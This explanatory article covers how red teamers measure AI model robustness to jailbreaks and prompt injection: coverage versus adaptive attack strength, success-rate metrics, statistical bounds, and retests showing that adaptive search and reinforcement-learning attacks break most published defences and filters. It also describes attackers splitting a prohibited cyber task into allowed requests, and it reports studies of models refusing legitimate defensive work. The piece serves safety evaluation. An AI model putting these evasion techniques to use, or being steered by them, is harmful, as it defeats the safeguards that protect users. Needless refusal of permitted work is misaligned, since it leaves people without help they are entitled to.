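# Prompt coverage and adaptive attack strength in adversarial testing of AI models

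## What prompt coverage and attack strength measure

Red teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. Developers of AI models and outside researchers use it to find inputs that lead a model to do what it was trained not to do, and increasingly to measure how often such inputs work. They can measure this in two quite different ways. In one, testers collect a large set of prompts, send each to the model once and count the failures. In the other, they pick a goal and keep attacking, revising the attack after every refusal, until the model complies or they run out of attempts. Prompt coverage, the number of distinct prompts and kinds of harm in a test, describes how widely the testers looked, while attack strength describes how hard they pushed toward any one goal.

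Most attacks on language models are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in material that an AI agent reads, that the agent then follows against its user's wishes. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish a jailbreaker, who is a user acting against the intent of the model's designer, from the author of a prompt injection, who is an outsider acting against the user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes prompt injection to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, which lets anyone who controls the data insert instructions into it.

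In this field, a request is the harmful thing an attacker asks for, however they word or disguise it. Tests of agents use scenarios instead, each a fixed situation with a task for the agent and a goal for the attacker. A technique is a way of building an attack, such as persuasion or disguise, rather than a particular wording.

Adversarial tests also need a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. The judge can be a list of keywords, a trained classifier, a second language model or a person (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, 2025). In agent tests, a program can often check the outcome directly, such as whether an email left the account. Harmful text is harder to score. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out that model judges do worse than people, that an attack can fool both the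 judge and the target, and that a defence built on a filter much like the judge will get near-perfect scores regardless of its quality. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example of two systems that each fail half the time. The judge is right about 80% of the outputs of each, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because it makes more missed detections than false alarms on the first system and more false alarms than missed detections on the second.

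### Threat models

A success rate means little unless we know what the attacker knew and could do. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper is about image classifiers, but the division also applies fairly easily to language models.

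An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box access, where the attacker sees the model's parameters and can calculate how small changes to the input affect the output, to black-box access, where the attacker only sends inputs and reads replies. Nasr and colleagues include an intermediate case in which the attacker also sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" attacker, who has no direct access to the model. NIST divides attackers' capabilities into querying the model, controlling resources it reads, controlling its training data and controlling the model itself. The attack budget is the number of attempts or the amount of computing power, time or human effort that the attacker may use.

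Damianakis and Psounis (2026) give an example of a full threat model in *AUTOPI*, which describes an automated red teamer for prompt injection. The attacker cannot see the model's parameters or the developer's standing instructions, and it isn't told which defences are in place. It does know the user's task and the injection goal. After each attempt, it sees a transcript of what the agent visibly did and learns whether the goal was met. In one configuration, it can make up to 529 attempts per scenario. Damianakis and Psounis call this setup deliberately permissive, because a real attacker rarely knows the deployment so well and risks detection with every failure.

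How much knowledge and computing a test should grant the attacker depends on its purpose. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in cryptography that the defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues also allow large amounts of computing, because they want to find out whether a defence works at all, not how much computing it takes to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics chips can break in 24 hours does not have the kind of hardness that cryptography provides. That standard seems right for a claim of robustness, but someone worried mainly about casual misuse may care a good deal whether an attack takes a day or two minutes.

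### The grid of requests and attacks

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a jailbreak test as a set of base prompts, each stating a harmful request, and a set of transformations that turn a base prompt into an attack. Together these form a grid with one row for each request and one column for each attack. Each cell holds the probability that one attempt with that attack succeeds on that request. It is a probability because models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail now and work a minute later. The numbers below are invented.

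| Chance of success per attempt (invented) | Unaltered request | Persona | Translation | Encoding | False authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Request 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Request 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Request 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Request 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tester who sends each of the 25 prompts once should expect 2.2 successes, an average success rate of 8.8%. The best single attack is the one with the highest column average, which here is the persona, at 14%.

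The share of requests that at least one attack breaks within a given budget is much higher. If the attacker tries all five attacks once on every request, the probability of breaking request 1 is 0.5, request 2 is 0.4, and requests 3 and 4 are 0.6 each. For request 4, the persona and the false authority both fail with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 0.6 chance that at least one works. No attack breaks request 5, so the expected share is 42%. With five tries of each attack, or 25 attempts per request, the share rises to 77% if the attempts are independent. Both 8.8% and 77% are correct results for the same model and the same set of attacks.

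The ordering holds for any grid. The best column scores at least as high as the average of all the columns, and an attacker who can try every column on every row does at least as well as one who must use the same column throughout. Carlini and colleagues therefore tell researchers to take the most damaging attack for each input and then average over inputs, rather than report only the attack with the best overall average. They add that the two results are often very close in practice. This happens when one attack breaks nearly everything the others break. The results differ more when different attacks succeed on different requests, as in the invented grid.

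Researchers use "attack success rate", or ASR, for all of these quantities. The numerator is always a count of successes, but the denominator may be attempts, requests or scenarios. The more exact ASR@k is the share of scenarios that the attacker breaks at least once within k attempts, and for jailbreaks it can be the share of requests instead. Chouldechova and colleagues show how an unspecified ASR can mislead, using a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. One method scored 0.89 with 392 responses per request, where a request counted as broken if the most promising response was harmful. The other scored 0.31 with one response per request. The researchers who ran the comparison concluded that the first method was more effective. But if a request had only a 1% chance of success per attempt, at least one of 392 independent attempts would succeed about 98%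 of the time. Judge errors also matter more with repeated attempts, since one false alarm can mark a request as broken.

### Kinds of coverage

In its simplest sense, coverage is the number of distinct wordings in a test. It can also mean the range of harms tested. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxonomy with 5 broad areas of risk, 12 types and 61 specific harms. A prompt set that includes all 61 covers more kinds of harm than 10,000 prompts about fraud. Wordings and harms mostly concern the rows of the grid, while techniques concern the columns. In tests of agents, coverage also includes where the attack enters, which may be an email, a web page, a file or the output of a tool.

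In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) separate how a prompt injection attacker builds the injected text from how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants and how the attacker found the text. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, covers only the first of these, which it divides into six classes and 34 techniques. The classes cover changes to the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reasons for complying, the situation in which the model judges it and the form of the response.

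Damianakis and Psounis labelled the attack templates in public benchmarks this way and found that a benchmark's size was a poor guide to its variety. The 2,000 templates from a benchmark called ASB repeat the same 400 tool names inside different wrappers and cover two of the six classes, while the 154 from CyberSecEval cover all six. The agent benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate defences cover between two and four.

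Those are counts of the classes that a benchmark tries. Technique coverage, in the stricter sense, is the share of listed techniques with at least one successful attack. A low value can mean either that the model resisted the missing techniques or that nobody tried them properly. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes another automated red teamer for agents, counts distinct combinations of harmful consequence, injection method and environment, and reports as many as 96. Rewording one successful attack a hundred times would not increase that count.

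### Kinds of strength

Attack strength also has several components, and an attacker can be strong in one and weak in another. The basic distinction is between static attacks, which the tester fixes beforehand, and adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs for the particular target or revises based on its responses. Revision requires feedback, which may be a bare success or failure, a numerical score, or a full transcript with a diagnosis of what went wrong. The number of attempts is a separate component, since an attacker can send the same prompt a thousand times without learning anything from the responses.

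Attack strength also depends on the method of optimisation. Nasr and colleagues use four: gradient methods, which use the target model's internals to calculate promising changes to the text; reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on its own successes; search, such as a genetic algorithm that mutates the better candidates; and human red teaming. Gradient methods need the most access to the target model's internals, but Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable on language models and generally recommend the other three, so more access does not by itself make an attack stronger.

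Knowledge of the defence may be the easiest part of attack strength to overlook. Carlini and colleagues warn that existing attacks with default settings were developed against earlier defences. They can fail against a new defence because they are poorly suited to it, even though a modified version would succeed. An unsuitable attack is a weak test even with a large computing budget.

A live defence also seems to change which techniques people use. Damianakis and Psounis compared the benchmark templates with 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant and could revise their attempts. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of the competition templates and 5% of the benchmark ones. Text that fakes a trusted source appeared in 76% of the competition templates and 35% of the benchmark ones. Only about 2% of the competition's distinct submissions succeeded,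 so these shares describe what attackers tried, not what worked. Even so, a fixed set drawn from the benchmarks would have contained rather little of what people tried against this defence.

### Why untested techniques flatter the model

Robustness is a claim about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues call it a negative goal, because the defender has to show that no attack gets through, whereas the attacker needs only one that does. Damianakis and Psounis turn this into an inequality. Let C be the set of all technique classes and S the classes that a test includes. For each class c, let R_c be the model's survival rate against the best attacker confined to that class, meaning the share of scenarios that this attacker fails to break. Then

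min R_c over the classes in S ≥ min R_c over the classes in C.

Every class in S is also in C, so the minimum over C cannot be higher than the minimum over S. Leaving classes out can therefore make the model's worst result look better than it is, but never worse.

If each column in the invented grid is treated as a class and the attacker has unlimited attempts, the persona breaks requests 1 and 4, for a survival rate of 60%. Translation, encoding and false authority break one request each, for 80%. A test without personas would therefore put the worst case at 80%. Even 60% overstates robustness, because an attacker who can switch between techniques breaks every request except request 5, for a survival rate of 20%.

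More prompts do not close this gap. If the tester adds thousands of requests in the same proportions as the first five, the estimate of the average becomes more precise but stays near 8.8%. If the tester adds rewordings of the translation attack, the persona column is still missing. Carlini and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for an input that works instead of drawing inputs at random.

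Even a strong attacker is limited if it keeps to one technique. Using only the persona, it can succeed on no more than 40% of the requests in the grid, however many attempts it makes. Real attackers that learn from success can narrow in much the same way. In tests by Damianakis and Psounis, Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's widest search. But its successes covered only 21 of the 34 techniques, compared with AutoPI's 31, and over 99% of them included a claim of authority.

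R_c is also hard to estimate because it refers to the best possible attacker within a class, and no tester has one. A weak attacker leaves the estimate of R_c too high, just as a missing class leaves the minimum too high. Damianakis and Psounis cite a result in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker used only turn injection, a technique that fakes part of the conversation. An ideal attacker with every technique available would do at least as well as one limited to turn injection, because it could always choose turn injection. The general search did not make full use of that option, so its 60% overstated the model's robustness even though the test allowed every technique.

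## What large sets of distinct prompts establish

In September 2026, Scale AI, a company that red teams models for AI developers and other clients, sent six models the same 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. People wrote all the prompts, as single messages with no follow-up, to cover eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the worst result came from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. It produced a violation on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%.

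A language model judged the responses, counting one as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. A barely usable answer therefore counts as much as working attack code in these rates. Under Scale's fuller scoring rules, graders rate the request and the response separately, starting with the request because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. A working scanner is then a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target.

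IBM built a larger set from fewer original prompts. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against prompt injection trained into two small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. LLMON is a notation that puts each instruction and each piece of data in a labelled block. The model learns to carry out only the instructions that a separate execution block points to. IBM's security team then used eight attack strategies to expand 808 seed prompts from five datasets into about 15,000 attack prompts. Some attacks were direct, with the adversarial instruction in the user's own message, and others were indirect, with the instruction in material the model reads.

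Most of the strategies produce static attacks, which are either direct requests or the seed wrapped in fixed text. The most advanced strategy is adaptive: an attacking model writes each new turn of a conversation, for up to 20 turns, and a judge model decides whether the attack has reached its goal. Shbita and colleagues report the results for this strategy separately. They give the share of attacks that failed, which the table below converts to the share that succeeded.

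| Model and training | Indirect, fixed | Direct, fixed | Multi-turn, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, ordinary | 97.2% | 82.4% | 85.0% |
| 3B, LLMON | 15.4% | 62.9% | 72.0% |
| 8B, ordinary | 99.3% | 90.8% | 85.0% |
| 8B, LLMON | 20.2% | 67.3% | 63.0% |

The defence worked far better against indirect attacks, as expected from its design, because there is no boundary between instructions and data to enforce when the user is the attacker. More surprisingly, the adaptive attacks were not consistently stronger than the fixed direct ones, and they did slightly worse against the larger LLMON model. The comparison is rough because the multi-turn attacks differ from the direct ones in more than their ability to adapt. Still, an adaptive attacker with one conversation of 20 turns is not necessarily strong.

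The choice of fixed prompts also made a large difference, and one benchmark alone would have made the problem look solved. The larger LLMON model followed the injected instruction in 0.02% of cases on one published benchmark of indirect prompt injection, 3.1% on another, and 20.2% in the security team's test.

### What prompt sets do well

A broad prompt set can reveal a kind of harm that developers have neglected. *Section 8*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances to its standard tests. The model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests overall, 1.4 percentage points below an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Almost all of the gap came from the new category, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Testers would not have found this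 weakness by attacking the older categories harder.

Prompt sets are also suited to comparing models. Scale tested every model on the same prompts and applied the same standard for a violation, which avoids the mismatched success rates that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. The gap between 44% and 16% is much too large to be sampling error, which is about 2 percentage points either way for a rate of 44% on 1,849 independent prompts.

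Smaller differences are harder to establish. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a test with 2,100 prompts per model has only a 59% chance of detecting the difference between a 0.5% failure rate and a 1% failure rate. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,700 prompts per model. The calculation treats the two models' results as independent, and comparing them prompt by prompt on a shared set can give a better chance of detection. Even so, Scale's two best models, which both have failure rates under 1%, may well be too close to rank.

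Developers can also rerun a set on each new model to catch regressions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports one. The model responded undesirably to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor in multi-turn tests. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs regression tests on jailbreaks it already knows about. The prompts differ, so neither company's figures are comparable with Scale's, but each developer can see whether its own model has improved or worsened.

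Finally, prompt sets can measure how often a model refuses legitimate requests. Attacks that search for harmful compliance don't measure this, and a model that refused everything would pass every jailbreak test. The problem is especially serious in cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 real examples to study refusals of authorised defensive work described in the same language as an attack. Scale writes one topic four ways and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Mythos Preview had failures on controlled substances, but it refused only 0.06% of benign requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports improvement on both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals.

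### What zero failures prove

Suppose one of the models had produced no violations on Scale's set. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the n prompts are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This approximation is the rule of three. It comes from a 1983 paper by the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. For 1,849 prompts with no violations, the bound is 0.16%. Scale's best two models had violation rates "under 1%", which could mean as many as 18 violations each. A model with 18 would have an upper bound of about 1.4%.

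The bound is weaker for any one part of the set. If Scale had spread its prompts evenly, each capability category would contain about 231, and no failures among those would give a bound of 1.3%. Each tactic would have about 92 prompts, for a bound of 3.2%. Each combination of category and tactic would have about 12, for which the exact formula gives a bound of 22%. So even if a test covers every combination without a failure, the failure rate in any one of them could plausibly be high.

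The value of a clean result also depends on how rare a failure would have to be before we stopped worrying about it. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would get through all 1,849 prompts without a failure about 16% of the time. At one in ten thousand, it would do so 83% of the time. Kaur argues that prompt sets are therefore still useful, giving good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones. With 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

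All these rates are averages over prompts and responses, so they do not show how many prompts could eventually produce an unsafe response. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compares 5 responses per prompt with 150, on 5,694 prompts. For a Qwen model, the share of unsafe responses was 7.50% with 5 responses and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled from 771 to 1,554. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the average, but they missed about half of the prompts that failed at least once in 150 responses.

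### How many prompts are 15,000 prompts?

The rule of three assumes independent prompts, and 15,000 variants of 808 seeds are not independent. If a model refuses a seed in one wrapper, it is more likely to refuse the same seed in another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) discusses the same problem in ordinary benchmarks, such as those that translate one question into many languages. A group of related questions counts as a single observation if its results are perfectly correlated, and each question counts as a separate observation if they are uncorrelated.

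The usual correction gives an effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would estimate the average equally well:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

Here m is the number of variants per seed and r is the correlation between their results. The IBM set has about 15,000/808 = 18.6 variants per seed. The correlation is unknown, so the values of r below are assumptions. The last column applies the rule of three to a hypothetical test with no failures, although IBM's test did have failures.

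| Assumed r | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound if nothing failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 5,440 | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 1,530 | 0.20% |
| 1 | 808 | 0.37% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the 15,000 prompts carry about as much information as 1,530 independent ones, which is fewer than Scale's 1,849 would provide if those were independent. Adding more variants per seed would only raise this effective sample size toward a limit of 1,616, the number of seeds divided by the correlation. Doubling the number of seeds, with the same number of variants each, would double the effective sample size.

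Kaur notes that the correction formula describes the variance of an average, so putting its result into the rule of three gives a rough guide rather than an exact bound. A better method models the correlation directly. Testers also can't estimate how strongly failures cluster from a run with no failures, so they have to take r from elsewhere or assume a value. Scale's prompts may not be fully independent even though people wrote each one, because prompts that use the same tactic may succeed or fail together. The 0.16% figure is therefore a best case.

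Repeated responses to one prompt form a group as well. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful results on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and in one of the four cases only about half of the responses were harmful. Four out of 328 is a valid rate per prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out the rate per response.

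### Why the bound does not cover an attacker

Even a perfectly independent sample of prompts bounds the failure rate only for prompts drawn the same way, and an attacker who searches for failures draws them differently. Someone who has found one reliable technique will use it every time, so the failure rate for that attacker can be close to 100% even if the model passed the whole test. Kaur states the general result that, without an assumption linking the test prompts to the prompts a model will receive in use, zero failures in testing place no upper limit on failures in use.

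Kaur also compared prompts from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with the user queries. As Kaur acknowledges, this does not settle whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary users. A large public collection of real attack traffic would help, but Kaur knows of none. Such a collection would also go out of date, because attackers abandon what fails and repeat what works. Fixed test prompts go out of date too, and some well-known static attacks almost always fail against current models.

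Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes an attack that a single-turn set would miss. The model's safeguards reached the ceiling of Anthropic's coverage test, which measures the share of known harmful cyber examples that they flag. Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs, an outside red-teaming company, to attack the safeguards. In ten sessions, its testers split a prohibited task into defensive or educational requests, each of which Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve similar results unaided, so the practical harm may be small. Even so, a test that scores one message at a time would probably have counted no violations, because the policy allowed each request.

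Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. This result does not support the 0.05% bound that the rule of three would give for 6,500 independent trials, because the testers chose their requests based on earlier responses. In Kaur's terms, an expert who sends a hundred such probes has run one trial, and an independent repetition requires starting again with a different person or random seed.

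One trial of this kind can still be strong evidence. Kaur imagines a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much, if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable models on 0.05%. These numbers are illustrative. A real tester would have to measure the campaign's success rate on a model already known to be unsafe, and at least put a limit on its success rate against acceptable models.

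### The older debate about software testing

Software engineers argued decades ago about a similar question, whether systematic coverage shows that a program is reliable. In partition testing, the tester divides a program's inputs into classes and tries a few from each, much as red teamers fill in a taxonomy of harms. Random testing ignores the classes and draws inputs as they would occur in use. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) found that partition testing usually had only a small advantage over random testing, even though it uses what the tester knows about the program.

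The study simulated programs with different failure rates in different classes of input, and compared the chances that random testing and partition testing would find at least one failure with the same number of tests. Across many variations on an earlier model, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. In one case, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests. Partition testing had a clear advantage only when it concentrated tests where failures were likely. Whether the inputs within a class all behaved alike, which had been the usual reason for dividing them up, mattered much less.

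In Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos Preview, the controlled-substances category had a much higher failure rate than the rest of the set, so adding it exposed a weakness. Testing in seven languages also increased coverage, but it found minimal differences between them.

Hamlet and Taylor were more critical of coverage as a sign of reliability. They calculated that if a tester tries one input from each of 100 classes and nothing fails, the tester can be highly confident only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. To be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a million, the tester needs about 4.6 million successful inputs drawn from typical use. (This is the rule of three, with 4.6 replacing 3 for the higher confidence level.) Choosing the classes cleverly cannot make up for running far fewer tests. Other researchers later showed that partition testing is never worse than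 random testing at finding a failure if each class gets tests in proportion to its size, but that does not reduce the number of tests needed for confidence.

Hamlet and Taylor trace much of the confusion to two different purposes of testing. A tester who wants to find failures should try peculiar inputs, while one who wants confidence in everyday performance needs typical ones. Hamlet and Taylor especially distrust a release test assembled from old debugging tests, because passing those tests means little once programmers have fixed the faults they exposed. A set of known jailbreaks is useful for checking that old attacks still fail, but it has the same weakness, because a developer who has trained the model against those attacks should expect the model to pass.

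Hamlet and Taylor's preferred standard, random testing, relies on a stable pattern of typical use, so it is better suited to measuring unnecessary refusals than resistance to attack. They also make an exception for catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that typical use reveals them only when it is too late. They see no way to test for these failures except to construct classes of inputs designed to trigger them.

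## Published defences retested by adaptive attackers

Researchers who propose a language model defence usually test it themselves, often against a fixed set of known attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations retested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. Two of the defences target jailbreaks and ten target prompt injection, and most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded against ten of the 12 in at least 90% of cases on at least one underlying model. The exceptions were PIGuard, at 71%, and Data Sentinel, which needed a different measure. Nasr and colleagues presented the work at USENIX Security 2026.

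### The attack loop

All the attacks follow the same four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by trying them on the defended system, selects the most promising, and uses those to update how it generates the next batch. The four versions differ mainly in what generates the candidates and how much information the score provides.

For the gradient version, Nasr and colleagues used a published algorithm called GCG and applied it to only one defence. With its standard settings, GCG sends the target 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to optimise a string of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words).

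In the reinforcement learning version, a language model without safety training writes a candidate attack, receives the target's reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It runs 32 of these sessions for each test case and trains on the scores. The attacking model also receives the methodology section of the paper describing the defence, so part of adapting the attack to that defence is automatic.

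In the search version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of earlier attempts with their results and writes eight new ones. A second model rates each result from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure would not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The algorithm stores the best attempt found in each of several ranges of length and diversity, to keep the attempts varied. Each scenario was limited to 800 attempts, although progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200.

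The fourth version used more than 500 people, who took part in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. After each submission, they saw the agent's reasoning and tool calls and learned whether the attack had worked. Shorter successful texts earned more points.

Automated attackers can also learn to exploit the score. Against one defence, the reinforcement learning attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed only that language models tend to echo repeated text. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

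### Results by type of defence

Prompting defences change the instructions around untrusted text. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. The search attack broke each of them more than 95% of the time. A third defence, RPO, adds a protective prompt that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks. RPO failed on 98% of harmful requests under the reinforcement learning attack and 96% under the gradient attack. The same kinds of attack worked with and without these defences, which suggests that the added prompts blocked particular texts but didn't correct the underlying weakness.

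Other developers train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence of this type, failed on every request when attacked with reinforcement learning, and StruQ, a prompt injection defence, failed in every case tested. MetaSecAlign, whose developers had reported a 2% success rate for static attacks, failed in 96% of scenarios against a search-based attack. Nasr and colleagues compare this to earlier work on image classifiers, where training on attacks gave real robustness only if developers kept generating new attacks against the model during training.

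Filters are separate classifiers that try to catch an attack before it reaches the model or before the reply reaches the user. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the search attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The attacker had the advantage of seeing the filter's confidence score.

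The last group of defences relies on a secret the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. The reinforcement learning attacker still got the target to perform the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence. Testers who stopped early in training would have concluded that Data Sentinel worked, because the attacker scored badly until it found a few partial successes and then improved quickly.

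MELON, the other defence in this group, runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as caused by the untrusted text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% with information about how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking all 12 defences, because the tests differed. However, they ran seven of them on the same 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. In the table, "fixed" is the share of scenarios broken by one standard AgentDojo attack, and "search" is ASR@800. The median covers only scenarios that the search broke. The last column is the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini completed.

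| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Search | Median attempts | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | Search | Median attempts | Gemini: ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 | 39% |
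| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 | 39% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Even a defence that did nothing would have shown a 0% attack success rate on that model in the static test.

The table also shows why the same attack should also be run on the undefended model. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a larger drop than sampling error would explain with 80 scenarios. On Gemini it made almost no difference. PIGuard helped on both models, but with it Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Results varied considerably between runs, and the search had only one run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues expect that the search would break GPT-5 Mini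 much more often with a larger budget.

### People against the search attack

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack on 29 scenarios. The people collectively broke every scenario, while the search broke 69% with 800 attempts at each. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario independently and any single success counted. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search. The participants were also at a disadvantage, because nobody told them which defences they faced, or whether there was one.

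The competition also paired challenges with and without a defence, measuring success per submission. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, adding MELON lowered the rate from 11.1% to 0.4%. The higher rate with PromptGuard doesn't show that it helps attackers, because the rate depends heavily on who submitted what. The prizes encouraged people to keep shortening attacks that already worked, and many other submissions may have come from beginners or scripts. For GPT-5 with and without the Protect AI detector, the published rates are all 0.0%, which is consistent with the statement that participants beat every challenge only if their successes were too rare to show after rounding.

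### Earlier retests of image classifiers

Some of the same researchers had done this twice before, with defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients. Attackers use gradients to work out how to change an image, and these defences made the gradients useless without removing the images that fool the classifier. An attacker could recover usable gradients by approximating the part of the defence that hid them, or by averaging over the defence's random choices.

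Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences that hid their gradients. They only partially broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, where their attack succeeded 45% of the time, though *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) counts all seven as circumvented. The developers of another defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to carry it out and reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training, which means training on attacks, and their more modest claims held up.

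The 2018 paper recommended that developers define a realistic threat model, make specific claims that others could test, and run an adaptive attack on the completed defence. If they then change the defence, they need a new attack that accounts for the change.

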